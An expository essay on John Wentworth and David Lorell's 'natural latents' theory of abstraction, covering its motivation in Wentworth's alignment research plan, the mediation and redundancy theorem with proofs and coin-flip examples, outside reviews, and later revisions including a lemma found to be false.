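# Wentworth and Lorell's "Natural Latents: The Math" and its place in their alignment research agenda

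## What the agenda expected from a theory of abstraction

John Wentworth and David Lorell published *Natural Latents: The Math* in late December 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts a good deal of theoretical work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The post is about when two agents who make the same predictions about the world must also share a concept. This isn't guaranteed, since two forecasters can assign the same probability of rain to every day of the year while reasoning with quite different variables, and they may be unable to follow each other's notes. Wentworth and Lorell give conditions under which translation is possible, and they call a variable that meets them a natural latent.

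By then Wentworth had worked on abstraction for almost four years. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, his yearly account of his research strategy, he called the natural latents framework the most legible progress of the past year. Judging that remark requires knowing what he had wanted from a theory of abstraction since 2021 and what state the theory was in by the spring of 2023, according to two outside reviews.

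### The Plan, and why it runs through abstraction

Wentworth posted the first version of the strategy, *The Plan*, in December 2021. It had two working steps. The first was to clear up the basic confusions about agency: whether a bacterium has a world-model, what sort of thing a human value is, and how to find the goals inside a trained network. The second was to build an AI that learns human values correctly and optimises for them. He gave this better than even odds of working in time, and his median guess was that human-level AI was 10 to 15 years away.

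A year later he gave up the fixed target. The candidates now included human values, corrigibility (roughly, an AI's willingness to accept correction) and simply doing what the person giving the instruction meant. He planned to examine an AI's own concepts to find out which of these targets they could express. The 2023 plan is therefore to understand abstraction and agency well enough to read a network's internals reliably, look through its concepts for a good target, and write that target into the machinery that steers its behaviour. He calls the last step "retargeting the search". It assumes that trained systems contain a general search procedure that takes a goal as an input.

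All of this depends on translating between a person's model of the world and a machine's. Suppose someone plants a tree and wants it to actually be healthy, not just to believe that it is. Her wish is about "the tree", which is a variable in her model of the world, rather than about quantum fields. To give a machine her wish, one must find what in the world that variable tracks, and then which part of the machine's model tracks the same thing. An error at either step gives the machine a different goal, perhaps one about her reports on the tree.

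An agent's ontology is the set of concepts or variables it uses to model the world. Wentworth complains that existing interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside trained networks) chooses the network's ontology for it. Researchers declare that single neurons, or directions in the space of activations, stand for concepts, and then find that each one responds to several unrelated things. He takes this as a sign that they chose the wrong units. Others take it as evidence that networks are hopelessly complicated. Wentworth once thought the same of living organisms, but changed his mind after reading a textbook on the design of biological circuits.

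Wentworth's hope rests on the natural abstraction hypothesis. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page divides it into three claims: for most systems, the information that matters far away is much lower-dimensional than the system itself; these low-dimensional summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use; and a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones. The hypothesis would not by itself guarantee alignment. Wentworth estimated a roughly 10% chance that simply rewarding a network for behaviour people approve of would produce a good result. Human raters make systematic errors, and a network that predicts their ratings well has learned those errors too.

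### A gas in a box

The standard example is a gas at equilibrium. Take two small regions of it, some distance apart, and let X₁ and X₂ be their full microscopic states, down to the position and velocity of each molecule. The two are not independent: fast molecules in one region make fast molecules in the other more likely, because the regions share a temperature. But once an observer knows the temperature and pressure, further study of the first region teaches her practically nothing about the second. This is conditional independence. With Λ for the pair (temperature, pressure),

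P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

A latent variable Λ is one that an agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. In *Natural Latents: The Math*, Wentworth and Lorell define a latent by the distribution P(Λ | X), which gives the probability of each value of Λ given the data X. Two agents can therefore agree completely on P(X), the distribution of the data, but use different latents to explain it. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) later made the resulting question precise in *Natural Latents*, where they ask when one agent can guarantee that its latents are a function of the other's.

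"Practically nothing" needs a measure, and the theory uses the KL divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂ ( P(x) / Q(x) ),

which gives in bits how far a distribution Q is from the true distribution P. Suppose two fair coins always land the same way, and a model Q treats them as independent. The two outcomes that occur have true probability 1/2 each, Q gives them 1/4 each, and the divergence is exactly 1 bit. For the gas, P is the true joint distribution of X₁, X₂ and Λ, while Q is the one in which the regions are exactly independent given Λ. The divergence is then tiny.

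To explain why an alien mind should also arrive at the concept of temperature, Wentworth borrows an argument from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of alignment. Someone with near-perfect knowledge of a gas's starting state and enormous computing power could predict the velocity of a single particle after a long time. Everybody else, however clever, ends up with the same bell-shaped distribution of velocities, whose only free parameter is the average energy, so being slightly smarter would not lead to a slightly better concept. The argument is convincing for a gas, but trees and windows are far from equilibrium, and the agenda needed mathematics to establish how much of the argument carries over to them.

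### The Telephone Theorem and the maximum-entropy form

Wentworth (2023), in *The Lightcone Theorem*, said that his main foundation for about a year and a half had been *The Telephone Theorem* (2021). It is named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂ and so on what the later players hear, each depending only on the one before. The mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ, the number of bits one gives about the other, never increases along the line and can't be negative, so it approaches a limit, and each step far down the line loses almost no information. Wentworth then proved that a step preserves information perfectly only through a deterministic constraint, meaning that some function of Mₙ equals some function of Mₙ₊₁ with probability 1, and the value of that function contains all the information in Mₙ about M₀.

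When the theorem is applied to physical systems, the "messages" are nested layers, each of which separates what lies inside it from what lies outside. For the gas, the layers can be snapshots of all the molecules at successive moments. Energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay the same from one snapshot to the next, so information about them lasts, while chaos destroys all other information. Physicists already use these variables to describe a gas. The approach was also attractive in practice because looking for constraints means solving equations, which is far easier than integrating over all the variables of a large system.

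The trouble is that the constraint carrying the information is sometimes exact only in the infinite limit. Wentworth himself gives the example of cutting two copies of a piece of string, then two copies of each copy, and so on, with each cut adding a random error of standard deviation σ. No layer of copies exactly matches the next, but the average length changes less and less from layer to layer, and in the limit it still gives the original length to within about σ.

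A second strand of work dealt with what remains once one has the summary. Even with a short summary θ in hand, the distribution of all the molecules given θ might take an exponentially large table to write down. Wentworth hoped that it would have the exponential-family form

P(x | θ) = h(x) · exp( η(θ) · T(x) ) / Z(θ),

where T(x) is a short list of features of the data, η(θ) their weights, h a fixed factor and Z a normaliser. Such distributions have maximum entropy: relative to the baseline h, they assume nothing beyond the average values of T. The Boltzmann distribution of physics, in which a state's probability falls exponentially with its energy, is one of them. Wentworth generalised an old result from statistics, the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, to show that if a sparsely connected system admits a low-dimensional summary of everything the data reveal about θ, then all but a few exceptional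 variables follow this form. He had no proof that natural abstractions satisfy the premise.

In 2022 Wentworth also tried to do without the layers. *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of the agenda by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023), describes the procedure, which is to pick a variable at random, redraw it from its distribution given all the others, and repeat indefinitely. Any information about the starting values that survives must have been present in several places at once. In a rotating gear, the velocity of a single atom is lost, but the gear's speed survives because it can be estimated from any patch of the metal.

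### The timetable

In December 2021, Wentworth expected to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. He expected engineers to then apply them to neural networks while he moved on. The idea of a "thermometer of abstraction" drove the work. This instrument would measure abstractions in any system and present them in a standard form.

In his update at the end of 2022, Wentworth disclosed that he had privately estimated about 8 years for the whole plan, with 3 for the core concepts of agency and 5 for the theory-practice gap, his name for the work between having a correct theory and having a method that works on real systems. He thought he was on schedule, with 7 years to go. But he admitted that the algorithms for computing natural abstractions in simulated environments "basically didn't happen". He and Jeffery Andrade had tried the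 Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple local rules, and made no progress. An attempt to compute a restricted, "local" kind of abstraction in an image-generating network had gone well, though he had not written it up. He remarked that theory running ahead of practice can be a sign that the theory has lost contact with reality, but he judged the discrepancy too small to worry about yet.

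Wentworth believed he now had a satisfying proof of the maximum-entropy form, so he planned to work next on the algorithms it implied. Within about three months, Chan, Lang and Jenner report, he told them that the proof was wrong and that he put 80% on the whole statement being false. The practical programme for 2023 therefore no longer had the theorem it depended on.

### Two reviews

Chan, Lang and Jenner, who published in mid-March 2023, helped the agenda by writing out full proofs of the Telephone Theorem and the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which nobody had done in the year and a half since Wentworth sketched them. They also raised three objections. First, the rotation of a gear matters to somebody a few feet away but is noise to somebody in another galaxy, so a theorem about infinite distance discards the abstraction one wanted. Second, the definitions depend on how one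 divides the world into variables. If two particles always sit on the same side of the origin, their positions share information, but that shared information can disappear when the same pair is described by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Third, information theory leaves out how much computation it takes to use information. A scrambled message may contain all the information in the original and be useless to anyone who cannot unscramble it, so two minds could "share" an abstraction in this sense with no feasible way to translate between them.

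They added that the mathematics described all the shared information in a system at once and did not isolate individual concepts such as "tree". It also did not show that the summaries were small, though Wentworth had once called that "basically proven". Almost two years after he announced a project to test the hypothesis, there had been no major test.

Wentworth conceded the points about computation and infinite limits, both of which he was already working on, and said he had been overexcited about the dimension of the summaries. He said he ran experiments when they helped him find the right theory, and had done some small ones on networks that recognise handwritten digits. He disagreed about the choice of variables, arguing that physics is local, that locality gives a strongly preferred way to slice the world, and that how one describes each slice internally makes no difference to the result.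 One of the reviewers replied that physicists routinely describe large numbers of particles by their centre of mass, and that this is a reasonable description. I would side with the reviewer, except that locality does rule out most of the stranger redescriptions, though there was no theorem establishing which ones.

Soares published a shorter and harsher review twelve days later. He shared the hope behind the agenda and had questioned Wentworth about it at length the year before. He mainly criticized the theorem about redrawing variables because it holds only for an infinite set of them, and he pointed out that real things such as windows are finite in number. He had built an example in which the mutual information in the infinite system is not the limit of its values in ever larger finite systems, so one cannot treat the theorem as approximately true of large finite systems.

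Soares also thought that the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem came close to assuming its conclusion. Its premise is that a small summary of the evidence exists, and he wanted an explanation of why the world so often permits such summaries. Wentworth had been conflating two claims, that the shared quantities are few and that the evidence about them compresses well, and when Soares pressed him he agreed that there was a large gap in the inference from one to the other. In his public reply, Wentworth added that the conversations took place when he was most confident in the mathematics, and that he had underestimated how hard the finite case would be. He doubted that this explained the whole disagreement. Soares expected that any notion loose enough to include windows would admit a vast number of natural abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and aims would determine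 which of them it used. That is a dispute about actual minds, and Chan, Lang and Jenner had collected mixed evidence on it from neural networks.

### What the next step had to do

The larger ambition remained after the reviews. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* Wentworth hopes for a "grand theorem" showing that certain structures in any trained or evolved system tend to come to match natural abstractions in its environment. With such a theorem, researchers would know which units to look for inside a network and what in the world they correspond to. They could also build a "pragmascope", a new name for the thermometer of 2021. To use it, they would train a network on some environment, find the structures that the theorem picks out, and translate them into a form people can read.

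Getting from the mathematics of early 2023 to that goal meant meeting several separate requirements. Wentworth credits natural latents with meeting items 1 to 3.

1. The theory must hold for finite systems.
2. It must tolerate approximation, so that when its conditions nearly hold its conclusions nearly hold, with an error one can calculate.
3. It must work for any probabilistic model, without a graph of causes or a sequence of nested layers.
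4. It must either survive a change of variables or explain why one division of the world into variables is the right one.
5. It must give conditions under which a small summary exists, where the earlier theorem took one for granted.
6. It must isolate single concepts from the mass of information that the parts of a system share.
7. It must lead to a computation that people can run on a real network, and to a result they can check.

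## Natural latents and the theorem proved about them

The earlier theorems needed an infinite sequence of messages or an infinite set of variables. Wentworth and Lorell start with two observed variables, X₁ and X₂, and look for a latent that contains exactly the information the two variables share.

In a later non-mathematical post, Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with an art project. Alice draws random green and purple lines on a sheet. She sends Bob a copy with only the green lines, and he adds purple lines of his own. Anyone who has seen Alice's picture and wants to predict Bob's needs to remember only the green lines, because they contain everything the two pictures share and nothing else.

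### Mediation and redundancy

The "all" in that description becomes the condition of mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent for anyone who knows Λ. In symbols,

I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0,

where I(A; B | C) is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits that A gives about B to someone who already knows C. Once Carol, who is watching, knows the green lines, Alice's purple lines don't help her to predict Bob's picture.

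The "nothing else" becomes redundancy, which the 2023 post calls insensitivity. Either variable alone gives as much information about Λ as both together:

I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) = 0 and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) = 0.

Both pictures show all the green lines, so the second picture adds no information about them. A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both conditions. Alice's whole picture mediates but isn't redundant, because Bob's picture contains no information about her purple lines. A single green line is redundant but doesn't mediate, because the pictures still share the other green lines.

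With n variables, mediation means that all of them are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · … · P(Xₙ | Λ).

Redundancy means that leaving out any single variable loses no information about Λ. Formally, I(Λ; Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ) = 0 for every j, where X₋ⱼ is all the variables except Xⱼ. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a bicycle's colour in a photograph, which is still obvious with one pixel covered. Under a stricter form, strong redundancy, one can recover the latent from smaller portions of the data, such as a small patch of the photograph.

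Real cases satisfy these conditions only approximately, and a KL divergence measures the error in each. For two variables, these divergences equal the mutual informations above, so "to within ε bits" means replacing "= 0" with "≤ ε".

### The theorem

Take two latents, Λ and Λ′, perhaps belonging to different agents, and write X for the pair (X₁, X₂). The theorem has three premises:

- Mediation: Λ makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε₁.
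- Redundancy: either variable alone gives as much about Λ′ as both do, so I(Λ′; X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε₂ and I(Λ′; X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε₂.
- Independent latents: Λ and Λ′ are related only through the data, so I(Λ; Λ′ | X) ≤ ε₃.

It follows that

I(Λ′; X | Λ) ≤ 2(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃).

When the errors are zero, someone who knows Λ learns nothing further about X from Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell picture Λ as a pipe between X₁ and X₂. Any information present at both ends must have gone through the pipe, so Λ also contains it.

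Λ may contain any amount of irrelevant detail as long as it mediates, and Λ′ may be only a fragment of what X₁ and X₂ share. This suits the agenda's intended use, which *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* describes in a companion post that also sets out the method of proof. An agent has wishes about a redundant variable, as a person might wish for a tree to be healthy. If another agent's latents mediate, that agent's model already contains what is needed to express the wish.

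The theorem needs all of its premises, as two examples with fair coins show. Let X₁ and X₂ be two coins that always match, let Λ′ be the face they show, and let Λ be a constant. Λ′ is redundant, but Λ does not mediate, and Λ′ gives one bit about X that Λ lacks. Now make the coins independent and let Λ′ copy X₁. The constant Λ now mediates, but Λ′ is not redundant because X₂ does not determine it, and Λ′ again gives one bit about X that Λ lacks.

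The premise of independent latents also excludes a less obvious case. X₁ and X₂ are still independent coins, and Λ is a third coin unrelated to either. Λ′ is the exclusive-or of Λ and X₁, so it is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Λ mediates trivially. Λ′ passes the redundancy test because X₁ and X₂ give no information about it, either separately or together. But Λ and Λ′ together determine X₁. The latents are therefore dependent given the data, and I(Λ; Λ′ | X) is one bit.

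### The proof and its error bound

Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams, each representing a factorisation of the joint distribution, which they combine using the rules in *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*. One minor rule, about reordering variables, was wrong as they first stated it, but a restricted version is enough for this theorem. The theorem also has a proof of a few lines in ordinary information theory, which uses only the chain rule and the fact that mutual information is never negative. By the chain rule, the information in two variables is the information in one plus whatever the other adds.

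By the chain rule,

I(Λ′; X | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₂ | X₁, Λ).

Start with I(Λ′; X₂ | X₁, Λ). Someone who knows X₁ can go on to learn Λ and X₂ in either order, and the total information about Λ′ is the same:

I(Λ′; Λ | X₁) + I(Λ′; X₂ | X₁, Λ) = I(Λ′; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ′; Λ | X₁, X₂).

The right-hand side is at most ε₂ + ε₃ by redundancy and independent latents. Every term on the left is nonnegative, so I(Λ′; X₂ | X₁, Λ) ≤ ε₂ + ε₃. Exchanging X₁ and X₂ gives the same bound for I(Λ′; X₁ | X₂, Λ).

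To bound I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ), put X₂ alongside Λ′, which can only increase the information about X₁:

I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | X₂, Λ) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃.

Adding the two bounds,

I(Λ′; X | Λ) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂ + 2ε₃ ≤ 2(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃).

The middle expression is a slightly tighter bound than the one in the post. The post's bound is looser because the simple rule for combining diagrams adds up every error in every diagram, including some that don't affect the result. Wentworth and Lorell's September 2025 paper uses a stricter definition of redundancy and drops the premise of independent latents. Its bound has the tighter form, the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

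### Two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through one numerical example. A coin has an unknown bias, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Alice flips it 1,000 times and takes the median of her flips, which is the side that came up more often. Bob does the same with 1,000 flips of his own. Let X₁ be Alice's flips, X₂ Bob's flips, Λ the bias and Λ′ Alice's median.

The flips are independent given the bias, so ε₁ = 0. The median is a function of the flips, so it is independent of the bias given the flips, and ε₃ = 0. Redundancy holds only approximately. Bob's flips are nearly always enough to tell which side came up more often for Alice, but not when the coin is close to fair. The error is the average entropy of Alice's median given Bob's flips, which a short program calculates as 0.058 bits. Wentworth and Lorell check this with a rough argument: 1,000 flips determine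 the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That has probability 0.06, and the entropy is then about one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

The general bound is therefore 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave it as an exercise to show that 0.058 is enough. In the proof above, the 2ε₂ comes from adding I(Λ′; X₂ | X₁) to I(Λ′; X₁ | X₂). Alice's own flips determine her median, so I(Λ′; X₂ | X₁) is zero and only the 0.058 bits remain. Here the theorem bounds the entropy of Alice's median given the true bias, which is about 0.04 bits, so the 0.058 bound is fairly close. All these figures shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of flips. With 100 flips each, the redundancy error would be about 0.18 bits, and with 10,000 about 0.018.

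### The least and the most a latent can hold

A natural latent N is both a mediator and redundant, so it can take the place of either Λ or Λ′ in the theorem. If N replaces Λ, the theorem implies that no redundant variable gives any information about X beyond what N gives. N is therefore the most informative redundant variable, which Wentworth and Lorell call maximality. If N replaces Λ′, the theorem implies that every mediator contains all the information N gives about X, so N is the least informative mediator, which they call minimality.

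Minimality makes translation possible. If two agents agree on P(X), both use latents that mediate, and one agent's latent is natural, then that latent can be recovered from the other agent's latent, whatever the rest of the other agent's model is like. Among latents that mediate, only natural ones have this guarantee. *Minimal motivation of natural latents* explains that the other agent is free to use all of the data but one variable as its latent. With two variables, it could use X₁ itself, which mediates between X₁ and X₂ because nothing about X₁ is left to predict, or it could use X₂. A latent that can be recovered from every possible mediator must therefore be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. I think this is the best reason to care about these two conditions in particular, since translation would fail for some agents under any weaker pair.

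However, "recover" has a weak sense here. The theorem shows that N is a stochastic function of the other agent's latent, so one can generate N from that latent plus independent noise. It doesn't limit how much computation this takes, so Chan, Lang and Jenner's scrambled message is still as much of a problem as before.

Minimality and maximality also both assume independent latents, which the agents' models don't guarantee. P(Λ | X) specifies how a latent relates to the data, but not how it relates to another agent's latent. Wentworth and Lorell avoid this problem by resampling N from P(N | X) with fresh randomness. The new variable has the same joint distribution with X as the old one, so it satisfies mediation and redundancy to the same accuracy. It is also independent of everything else given X, so ε₃ = 0. In the exclusive-or case, resampling Λ′ turns it into a coin flip unrelated to anything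 else, so the counterexample no longer applies.

The drawback is that the theorem now applies to the new variable rather than to N. In the gas example, the new variable is the temperature and pressure estimated from the two regions, which may differ slightly from readings taken elsewhere in the box. If N is a function of the data, resampling gives N back, so this step is unnecessary.

### The die and its exact frequencies

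The added randomness also matters for another reason, which Wentworth and Lorell illustrate with a die of unknown bias. After many rolls, the bias is a natural latent to a good approximation, because the rolls are independent given the bias and any one roll hardly changes the estimate of the bias. The resampled latent is a bias drawn at random from the posterior distribution given the rolls.

The exact frequencies with which the faces came up fail both conditions, even though they are very close to the bias and contain no noise. Anyone who has the exact frequencies and all the rolls except one can count the faces and deduce the missing roll with certainty, so the rolls are far from independent given the frequencies. Leaving out one roll also loses information about the frequencies.

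For example, take 1,000 flips of a coin, with every bias equally likely as before. Given the first 999 flips, the last one adds about 0.0007 bits about the bias, but about 0.72 bits about the exact share of heads. The redundancy error is therefore about a thousand times larger for the share of heads, although the share and a bias sampled from the posterior typically differ by only a percentage point or two. The error is larger because the last decimal places of the share depend on each individual flip, and sampling from the posterior removes that detail. Wentworth and Lorell warn that the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to involve this point.

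### What happens to the bound with many variables

Applying the chain rule to each variable in turn extends the two-variable proof to n variables, with a bound of n(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃). This bound grows with the size of the system, which Wentworth and Lorell concede is "somewhat unimpressive".

The coin example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the 2,000 flips are treated as 2,000 separate variables, and Λ′ is still Alice's median. One of her flips can change the median only if her other 999 flips divide as evenly as possible, which has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. In that case, the flip carries about one bit of information about the median. So ε₂ is roughly 0.001, and the bound is 2 bits, which is useless because the median contains at most one bit. With the flips grouped into Alice's thousand and Bob's thousand, the bound was 0.12 bits.

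In their March 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping in general. They would split 1,000 die rolls into two blocks of 500, and they expect this to give much better bounds. Whether it does depends on how finely the latent records the bias. For a coin with the full bias as its latent, the single-flip bound is 1,000 × 0.0007, or about 0.7 bits. After the first block of 500 flips, the second adds about half a bit of information about the bias, so the grouped bound is 2 × 0.5, or 1 bit, which is slightly worse. Grouping helps when the latent is a coarse feature such as the median, on which two large samples nearly always agree.

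### The three claimed improvements

The 2023 edition of *The Plan* claims three improvements for natural latents: they apply to finite systems, allow approximation, and don't need a graphical model. These are the first three requirements listed earlier.

Wentworth is right that the theorem does not require an infinite system. It holds for two variables, and each can be a single coin flip. The system's size matters only through its effect on the approximation errors, which tend to be small when each part of the system contains a lot of evidence about the latent.

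He is mostly right about approximation too. Soares's complaint about the earlier theorem doesn't apply here, because the error in the conclusion is at most a known multiple of the errors in the premises, and one can calculate it for an actual coin. But the bound grows with n, and it assumes that both agents have exactly the same P(X). *minimal motivation of natural latents* concedes that small differences in their predictions can sometimes make the theorems fail badly.

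The graphical-model diagrams in the post are a notation for properties of a given joint distribution. The proof above does not need them, and it uses no causal graph or nested layers. Wentworth and Lorell also let the world contain other things, such as the gas between the two regions. These can have any relation to X, as long as X₁ and X₂ remain independent given Λ and the other things give no information about Λ′ beyond what X₁ or X₂ already gives.

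The theorem requires the agents to agree on how to divide the data into X₁ and X₂. Redescribing X₁ alone or X₂ alone in any reversible way doesn't change the mutual information. Wentworth had told his reviewers that the internal description of each slice of the world makes no difference, and for natural latents this is now provable. But a description that mixes the slices, such as the centre of mass of two particles and the distance between them, produces new variables that may have a different natural latent or none. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one division to another, so the fourth requirement, about changes of variables, is only partly met.

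Wentworth identified a large gap in the framework, which doesn't cover abstraction without uncertainty, as in pure mathematics. The concept of a group in mathematics captures something that many structures have in common, but nothing about those structures is random. If P(X) puts all its probability on a single value, X has zero mutual information with any variable, so every latent is trivially natural and the theorem can't distinguish a good concept from a useless one. He hoped that category theorists, who study mathematical structures through the mappings between them, would deal with this case.

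## Existence, uniqueness and robustness: how the theory was revised

The theorem states what follows for two agents if a natural latent exists, but often none does. In the 2023 post, Wentworth and Lorell give the example of two flips of a coin with unknown bias. The bias mediates between the flips, but one flip provides far too little data to estimate the bias.

If every bias is equally likely, the two flips match with probability 2/3 and share about 0.08 bits of information. With the bias as the latent, each redundancy condition has an error of about 0.20 bits, more than twice what the flips share. A constant latent satisfies redundancy exactly, and its mediation error equals the 0.08 bits the flips share. The hypercontractive inequality for correlated binary variables implies that no latent has a smaller total error than the constant. With more data, the bias's redundancy errors become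 smaller relative to the shared information. Two batches of 1,000 flips share about 3.9 bits, and each redundancy error is about half a bit.

### Impossible combinations and common information

A non-trivial natural latent can be exact only if some combinations of data never occur. Exact redundancy means that P(Λ | x₁) = P(Λ | x₂) for every pair of values x₁ and x₂ that can occur together. If all pairs can occur, every value of X₁ must give the same distribution for Λ. Λ is then independent of the data, and it mediates between X₁ and X₂ only if they are already independent of each other.

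When an exact latent carries information, the table of possible pairs falls into separate blocks. Either variable alone determines the block, and within a block the two are independent. The natural latent is the block's label. Alice's and Bob's pictures are an example, since pictures with different green lines never occur together.

Information theorists studied both conditions, redundancy and mediation, in the 1970s. Peter Gács and János Körner measured what two variables have in common by the largest entropy of any variable that one can compute exactly from either of them alone. Aaron Wyner measured it by the least information a variable must contain about the pair to make the two independent given that variable. In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, Gács and Körner sought the most informative redundant variable and Wyner the least informative mediator. The Gács–Körner measure never exceeds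 the mutual information, and Wyner's is never below it. For the two coin flips, the Gács–Körner measure is 0 bits, the mutual information is 0.08 bits and Wyner's measure is 0.43 bits. An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal.

The Gács–Körner measure is also extremely fragile, because it drops to zero if every pair of values has some positive probability, however small. Real measurements nearly always contain noise that has this effect, so a theory of exact natural latents would almost never apply in practice.

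### Finding a latent by resampling

The 2023 post proposed a way to construct a natural latent without guessing it first. One draws new values for all the data variables at once, each from its distribution given the original values of the others. The post conjectured that the result, X′, is an approximate natural latent whenever one exists. For example, if the data are three batches of 500 rolls of a die of unknown bias, one replaces each batch by sampling a bias that fits the other two original batches and simulating 500 rolls with it. The new batches preserve the bias but not the random details of the old rolls.

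In June 2024 Wentworth and Lorell proved this for three or more variables under strong redundancy, meaning that any one variable gives nearly as much information about the latent as all of them together. The original conjecture assumed only that all the variables but one would suffice, so the proof covers only part of it. If some latent has mediation error ε₁ and strong redundancy error ε₂, the redundancy error of X′ is at most 9ε₁ + 7ε₂, and its mediation error is no larger than its redundancy error. A large error in X′ therefore rules out any good natural latent.

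They tried the method on 24 noisy measurements of a single number. The number itself had a strong redundancy error of 2.139 bits, and X′ had a slightly lower error, 2.131 bits. The test also shows how demanding strong redundancy is. Leaving out one measurement reduced the information about the number by only 0.03 bits, while keeping only one reduced it by more than two bits.

Another conjecture concerned the maximum-entropy form, whose earlier proof Wentworth had withdrawn. If X′ is a natural latent, the joint distribution of X and X′ factors in two ways, and the Hammersley–Clifford theorem would turn the two factorisations into an exponential formula. But the theorem requires every combination of values to have positive probability, which an informative natural latent rules out. Probabilities close to zero cause similar problems in the approximate case. Wentworth and Lorell asked whether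 the exceptions might fall into a few recognisable types. The June 2024 proof supplied the resampling step but did not deal with the zero probabilities, so the maximum-entropy form remained unproved.

### Irrelevant noise

Even where natural latents exist, they aren't quite unique. In a June 2024 addendum, Wentworth and Lorell point out that if a coin's bias is a natural latent over 1,000 flips, then so is the bias together with the rainfall in Honolulu on 7 April 2033. The rainfall is independent of the flips, so including it violates neither condition. Both latents give the same information about the flips, but nobody can compute the second from the first. This is awkward for a theory of translation, because one agent's concept may include unrelated information that the other agent's model doesn't contain.

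The addendum removes the noise by requiring that the data nearly determine both latents. Write H(A | B) for the conditional entropy, the number of bits of uncertainty about A that remain for someone who knows B. Then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(Λ′; X | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X).

The 2023 theorem bounds the first term on the right, and the new requirement makes the second term small. The same holds with Λ and Λ′ exchanged, so each latent nearly determines the other.

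In July 2024, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* turned this into a new definition. A deterministic natural latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, and in the form Wentworth and Lorell later settled on, H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both close to zero, so either variable alone nearly determines the latent's value. Under the original, "stochastic" definition, X₁ may leave the value quite uncertain, as long as also knowing X₂ would not reduce that uncertainty.

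The stricter definition excludes some natural examples. A coin's bias is a real number, which no finite number of flips can determine, so H(Λ | X₁) is infinite. One can round the bias, but on a fine grid a batch of flips won't determine the rounded value, and on a coarse grid the batches remain correlated given the rounded value. This problem doesn't arise in the exact case, because one can discard the noise and keep the block label. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that in the approximate case, too, wherever there is a stochastic natural latent, there is a deterministic one with comparable errors. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof.

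In May they added another $500 for a related problem. *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* asks whether there is always a nearly deterministic redundant variable that contains the information in every other redundant variable. For exact redundancy, such a variable always exists, and Gács and Körner had defined it. A solution with reasonable error bounds would have earned both prizes.

### The withdrawn proof

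Wentworth and Lorell spent most of the next four months on the April problem. In August 2025 they closed its bounty with their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists".

The proof first redraws the latent from its distribution given only one of the variables, which makes one redundancy error exactly zero. It then improves the latent until no error can be reduced without increasing another. Wentworth and Lorell showed that at such an optimum, any two values of the latent that can occur with the same data must imply the same distribution for one of the variables. Merging those values gives a deterministic latent.

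The redrawing step relied on a lemma from an earlier post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Under the lemma, redrawing would multiply the remaining redundancy error by at most 9. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood set out to study the proof and improve its bounds, and after about 20 hours they found that the lemma was false.

To prove the lemma, Wentworth and Lorell scaled all the errors down by replacing the latent with an uninformative constant most of the time. They then treated the KL divergence as the square of an ordinary distance so that they could use Euclidean geometry. This approximation is good when the two distributions give each outcome nearly the same probability. But scaling shrinks both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If the true distribution makes a rare outcome a hundred times more likely than the other distribution does,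 the true divergence is about 2.2 times the approximate one, no matter how far the probabilities are scaled down. The discrepancy grows without limit as the ratio increases.

Gillen and Harwood's first counterexample had an error ratio just above 10, and with Lorell's help they found others in which the ratio has no upper limit. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own searches and attributed them to numerical error. They now thought the flaw was more than 80% likely to be fatal to a large part of their theory. That estimate was too pessimistic, since a false lemma doesn't make the conjecture false.

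At the end of October 2025, Lorell proved a version of the lemma for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. An outcome's probability under either distribution is at most twice its probability under the average, which limits how large the ratios can get. But nearly all the theory's other results are stated in terms of KL divergence, so the original conjecture still needed a proof.

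Harwood and Gillen, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), found good numerical evidence that the best deterministic latent is never much worse than the best stochastic one. They searched for counterexamples, and the highest ratio of deterministic to stochastic total error they found was about 1.82 for two binary variables and about 1.79 for three-valued variables. They came close to a full proof for binary variables that each take their two values equally often.

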